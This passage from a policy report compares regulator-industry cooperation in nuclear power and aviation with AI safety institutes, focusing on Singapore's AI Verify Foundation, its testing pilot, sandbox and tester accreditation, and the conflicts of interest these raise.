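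By then the industry was complaining about the method it had helped write. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its lobbying group, argued that a series of cautious assumptions made fires look more frequent and severe than they were, which could lead companies to spend money on the wrong repairs. This was a reasonable technical point because the estimates are multiplied together. If three estimates are each twice as high as they should be, the result is eight times too high. But every correction the industry wanted would also make its plants look safer. The NRC and EPRI settled some of these questions in later joint reports, using more fire records and new experiments.

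In another dispute the NRC became stricter. Its guidance had allowed companies to claim a large reduction in risk if they installed very sensitive smoke detectors in electrical cabinets. In the formula, a detector that lowered N from 0.2 to 0.02 would reduce the cabinet's estimated risk tenfold. The NRC then ran its own tests with NIST, found that the detectors gave less warning than it had assumed, and withdrew the guidance in 2016. An agency that depended on EPRI for all its experiments might never have learned this.

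Safety campaigners objected instead that plants did not comply with the older fire rules for years while companies and officials worked on the alternative. Cooperation can delay protection even when it produces a better method. An AI institute could make the same mistake if it keeps discussing best practice with developers long after it knows which basic precautions they lack.

### Conditions for cooperation

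Both agencies could work closely with industry because other arrangements limited the harm that friendly relations could cause. The AI institutes have only some of those arrangements.

| Condition | Aviation and nuclear power | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right to information | Yes | No | No |
| Power to stop an unsafe product | Yes | No | No |
| Budget that a partner company cannot withdraw | Yes | Yes | Yes, but small |
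| Separate people for joint work and judgement | Yes at the NRC; the FAA let Boeing's employees make some findings | No published rule, and some overlap | No published rule |
| Published terms for cooperation | Mostly | General memoranda, but not the research memorandum with Google DeepMind | Announcements only |
| Independent investigator of failures | NTSB in aviation; an inspector general at the NRC | None for AI incidents | None for AI incidents |

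Financial independence is the condition that the institutes meet best. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it licenses, but Congress sets that budget, and companies must pay even if they dislike the NRC's decisions. AI developers cannot cut the institutes' budgets either, but they can refuse access, which airlines and nuclear plants cannot do to their regulators.

These conditions don't guarantee good judgement. With the 737 MAX, the FAA had legal powers, public money and published rules, but it had let Boeing's employees make some of the decisions. The NRC didn't delegate its decisions, but it still made a bad one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 its staff wanted the reactor shut by the end of the year so that the operator could look for cracks. The operator asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then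 discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the company's costs, but the NRC's chairman disputed this.

In both cases, people who were not involved in the decision later obtained the records and published what had gone wrong. The AI institutes have no equivalent outside review, and METR saw the Mythos 5 transcripts only because the UK institute chose to share them.

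The institutes could meet two of the conditions without a new law by publishing the terms of their joint research and separating the people who help design a safeguard from those who judge it. The NRC separates its research and licensing staff, which shows that such a split is possible within a single agency, though it is easier with thousands of employees than with a hundred.

The UK government could also give its institute a right to information without turning it into a regulator. The NTSB, which cannot ground aircraft or change rules, has the legal power to demand evidence. It publishes its conclusions, and the Transportation Department must respond to its recommendations within 90 days. An AI institute with similar rights could keep helping developers repair their safeguards, because it would no longer need their goodwill to see the models. Developers could still reject its advice, as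 the FAA rejected the NTSB's for years. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to carry out its earlier recommendations as a contributing factor in the collision over Washington.

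## What Singapore's industry-membership model shows

The FAA and the NRC research safety with companies, but companies have no vote in either agency. Singapore works more closely with companies on AI. In June 2023, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media and also promotes the digital economy, set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop software and guidance for testing AI. Technology companies can join the foundation, and top-tier members vote on its direction.

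### Who runs the foundation

IMDA wholly owns the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit, according to the foundation's *About the Foundation*. The foundation appears to be a company limited by guarantee, a legal form without shareholders that many charities use. Under the foundation's membership charter, firms that join are members only by contract and have none of the rights that company law gives to members of such a company.

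The AI Verify Foundation has two membership tiers, Premier and General. The first Premier members were IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the Singaporean state investor Temasek. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023) also announced more than 50 General members, including Adobe and Meta. The Premier tier now has nine members, according to the foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Amazon Web Services, Dell and the AI-testing firm Resaro have joined, and Aicadium is no longer listed.

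Each Premier member appoints one person to a governing committee, and only these representatives can vote. The committee advises on strategy and sets the direction of the foundation's software. It can make decisions when two-thirds of the nine voting representatives are present, so four votes are enough at a meeting of six. IMDA has one vote, and IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have two between them.

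IMDA probably has more power than its single vote gives it. It owns the foundation, and the charter mostly lets the committee guide the organisation rather than run it. IMDA also publishes some of the most important testing guides under its own name. But outsiders can't see how often the companies get their way, because the committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise.

The charter does not state what members pay and leaves their obligations to separate agreements, but it does set rules for the code they contribute. The foundation releases its software under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. A member owns whatever it builds with that software but, unlike a company with an exclusive licence under a CRADA, cannot stop its rivals from using the original.

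### A separate institute for testing models

Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models. The foundation deals mainly with applications, the products that other organisations build on those models. A bank's chatbot, for example, may combine a Google model with the bank's own documents and filters. The chatbot can fail even if the model is good, perhaps because it looks up the wrong document.

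In November 2024, the Singapore AI Safety Institute led a trial of joint testing on one model together with the British and American institutes, which it describes in *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). It also shares material with IMDA and the foundation. Its *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* adapts IMDA's Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing applications that use language models.

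Membership has not replaced bilateral deals. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reported that IMDA and Microsoft formed a partnership in June 2026 on the safety of the most advanced AI. Microsoft has its own agreement with IMDA as well as a vote at IMDA's subsidiary.

### The framework and the toolkit

The foundation is named after AI Verify, a testing framework that predates it. IMDA developed the framework in consultation with companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the bank DBS, and released it for an international trial in May 2022, according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. Organisations use it to assess AI systems against 11 principles, such as fairness and transparency.

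In 2025 IMDA extended the framework to generative AI. AI Verify Foundation's *News* describes how IMDA and NIST then matched the new version to NIST's generative AI guidance. A company that operates in both countries can see where the framework and the guidance overlap and avoid repeating some of the work.

The foundation's other main tool is Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for testing language models and the applications built on them. Developers can use it before and after release to look for problems such as bias and harmful content. The Starter Kit explains which tests to run, and Moonshot can run some of them.

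Specialist testers do not seem to depend on Moonshot. In the foundation's 2025 pilot, ten testers used their proprietary platforms, and the others relied on custom scripts and libraries they already had. Free tools may be more useful to a small company that cannot afford a specialist.

### Seventeen applications in three months

The Global AI Assurance Pilot began in February 2025, and testing took place between March and May. It brought 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications together with 16 specialist testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Some participants found their own partners, and the foundation matched the rest. Two applications had two testers each, and one of the 16 firms only gave advice. About half the organisations were based in Singapore.

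The pilot accepted only applications that were already in use or intended for use. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it. Each deployer (the organisation offering the application) decided which risks mattered most. Most deployers were concerned about inaccurate answers, breaches of their industry's rules and harmful content, and far fewer about security.

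One of the applications summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital and recommends how doctors should monitor each patient. Besides checking the final recommendation, the testing firm, Softserve, compared the facts the model had taken from the reports with a human expert's version, and ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines. This let the hospital see whether a wrong recommendation came from misreading the report or misapplying the guidelines. The pilot report warns against relying on a general score for such summaries, because a summary can include nearly everything and still give the wrong number of polyps.

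PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI tested Changi Airport's chatbot. PRISM Eval tried thousands of times to get harmful answers out of it, while Guardrails AI invented different kinds of traveller and generated questions they might ask. The tests also measured how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered, which the UK institute's 40-fold comparison did not include.

Participants found it hard to decide what to test. In 13 of the 17 cases, they also had trouble finding or creating test data, and ready-made question sets were rarely suitable except in tests for harmful content. Most testers used a language model to grade answers, and many had people check its grades.

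The report contains much less about how well the applications performed. IMDA and the foundation "sought no access to the actual results" of the tests, so they could not report how many applications had serious faults or whether the deployers fixed them. The pilot shows that independent firms can test many different products quickly, but it does not show whether the products became safer.

The tests were also small. Many took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, including the deployer's time, and most used a few hundred test cases. Small tests often miss rare failures. If an application fails in a share p of conversations, the chance that n random tests will catch at least one failure is

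1 − (1 − p)^n

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, 300 tests have only a 26 per cent chance of catching it. In an essay in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts would give 99.99 per cent confidence of catching a failure that happens once in 10,000 times. But by the same calculation as above, 10,000 random prompts would have only a 63 per cent chance of catching it, and reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000. Testers can find failures faster by concentrating on likely weak points, but then they learn less about how often ordinary users would encounter them.

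### The Sandbox and the accredited testers

In July 2025 IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which tests can last up to three months. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group had 13 applications, so the total probably includes the pilot's 17. The new applications included a chatbot that gives children emotional support and another that answers junior doctors' questions about medication doses.

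Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), only the deployer and the tester see the results, unless one of them asks to share them. Participants can keep regulators out, and the foundation does not certify the applications. These rules make it easier for a company to volunteer a product that may have embarrassing faults. But the officials who write the guidance therefore learn mostly about methods, and may not know which failures are common. The FAA's inspectors had a similar problem when they could not use the airlines' pooled data.

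The Sandbox is also meant to help a commercial market for AI testing grow. The foundation warns deployers that a tester may use the programme to win paid work, particularly if it has already done a free test. In 2025 the foundation was working on paying part of the testers' fees. A tester that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, as an auditor does. The risk is greater if the deployer shows the results to customers than if it keeps them private, because a deployer that only wants to know whether its chatbot works gains nothing from a lenient test.

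In October 2026 the foundation accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had also been testers in the pilot. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular kinds of testing. Accreditation is free, so a small firm can afford to apply.

### How the model differs from bilateral red-teaming

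| | UK institute's red-teaming | Singapore's pilot and Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | Models and their safeguards, sometimes before release | Whole applications, many already in use |
| Who does the testing | Government staff | Private firms |
| Who receives the detailed results | The developer, officials and some other governments | The deployer and the tester |
| What everyone else gets | Some findings, methods and free software | Free software, guides and case studies |
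| Main pressure on the tester | Keeping access to a few developers' models | Winning or keeping a paying client |

Singapore's approach reaches many more organisations. The UK institute's red team would probably never work with a hospital or an airport, but either can use the Starter Kit or find a tester through the Sandbox. The foundation also does not need privileged access to the most capable models, so it would lose less than the UK institute if a developer withdrew.

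However, these tests could not replace the British ones. A test of a bank's chatbot is unlikely to show whether the model underneath could help someone make a biological weapon. The firms doing the testing also keep most of the detailed knowledge, so Singapore's officials learn how to organise testing but learn less than British officials about how particular safeguards fail.

### Whether members shaped the tests in their favour

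Companies influence the guidance. In October 2026 IMDA published a kit for testing AI agents after consulting more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. All three sell agents and have votes at the foundation. The UK institute also plans to consult developers on its best-practice guidance, but does not give them votes.

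No public evidence shows that members have weakened a test, but no published study appears to have looked for it. The kit for agents does not look especially lenient. Testers using it are meant to examine each step an agent took, including what information it used and whether it stayed within its permissions, so an agent could do badly even if it completed its task. The Starter Kit covered four risks when IMDA put it out for consultation in 2025 and five when it was published in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Even with more risks covered, the tests themselves could be easier.

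Testing applications instead of models is more convenient for the large members. If a chatbot built on Google's model fails in the Sandbox, the deployer has to deal with the result, and Google may never hear of it. But there is a good public reason for it, since Singapore's AI Safety Institute already tests models and few organisations were testing complete products. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell applications, so the guidance doesn't exempt them.

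Resaro has a more direct conflict of interest. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* records that, during the pilot, Resaro's representative Miguel Fernandes suggested formal accreditation for testing firms. Resaro is now a Premier member of the foundation that accredited it. Four firms outside the top tier also qualified, and Resaro was an experienced tester, so this does not prove favouritism. It is also unclear whether the governing committee had any part in the accreditation decision.

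However, the published rules do little to prevent favouritism. The charter does not require representatives to recuse themselves from votes that affect their own company. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page, written before the October launch, lists criteria for technical skill, track record, finances and capacity, but none for independence from the companies a firm tests. An auditor would face much stricter rules on independence.

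Singapore could keep members involved in writing its guidance and still check whether the guidance favours them. The AI Safety Institute could test a sample of applications from members and other companies twice, first with the published kit and then with questions that no company has seen. If members' applications do much better than the others on the kit but not on the new questions, the kit probably favours members.
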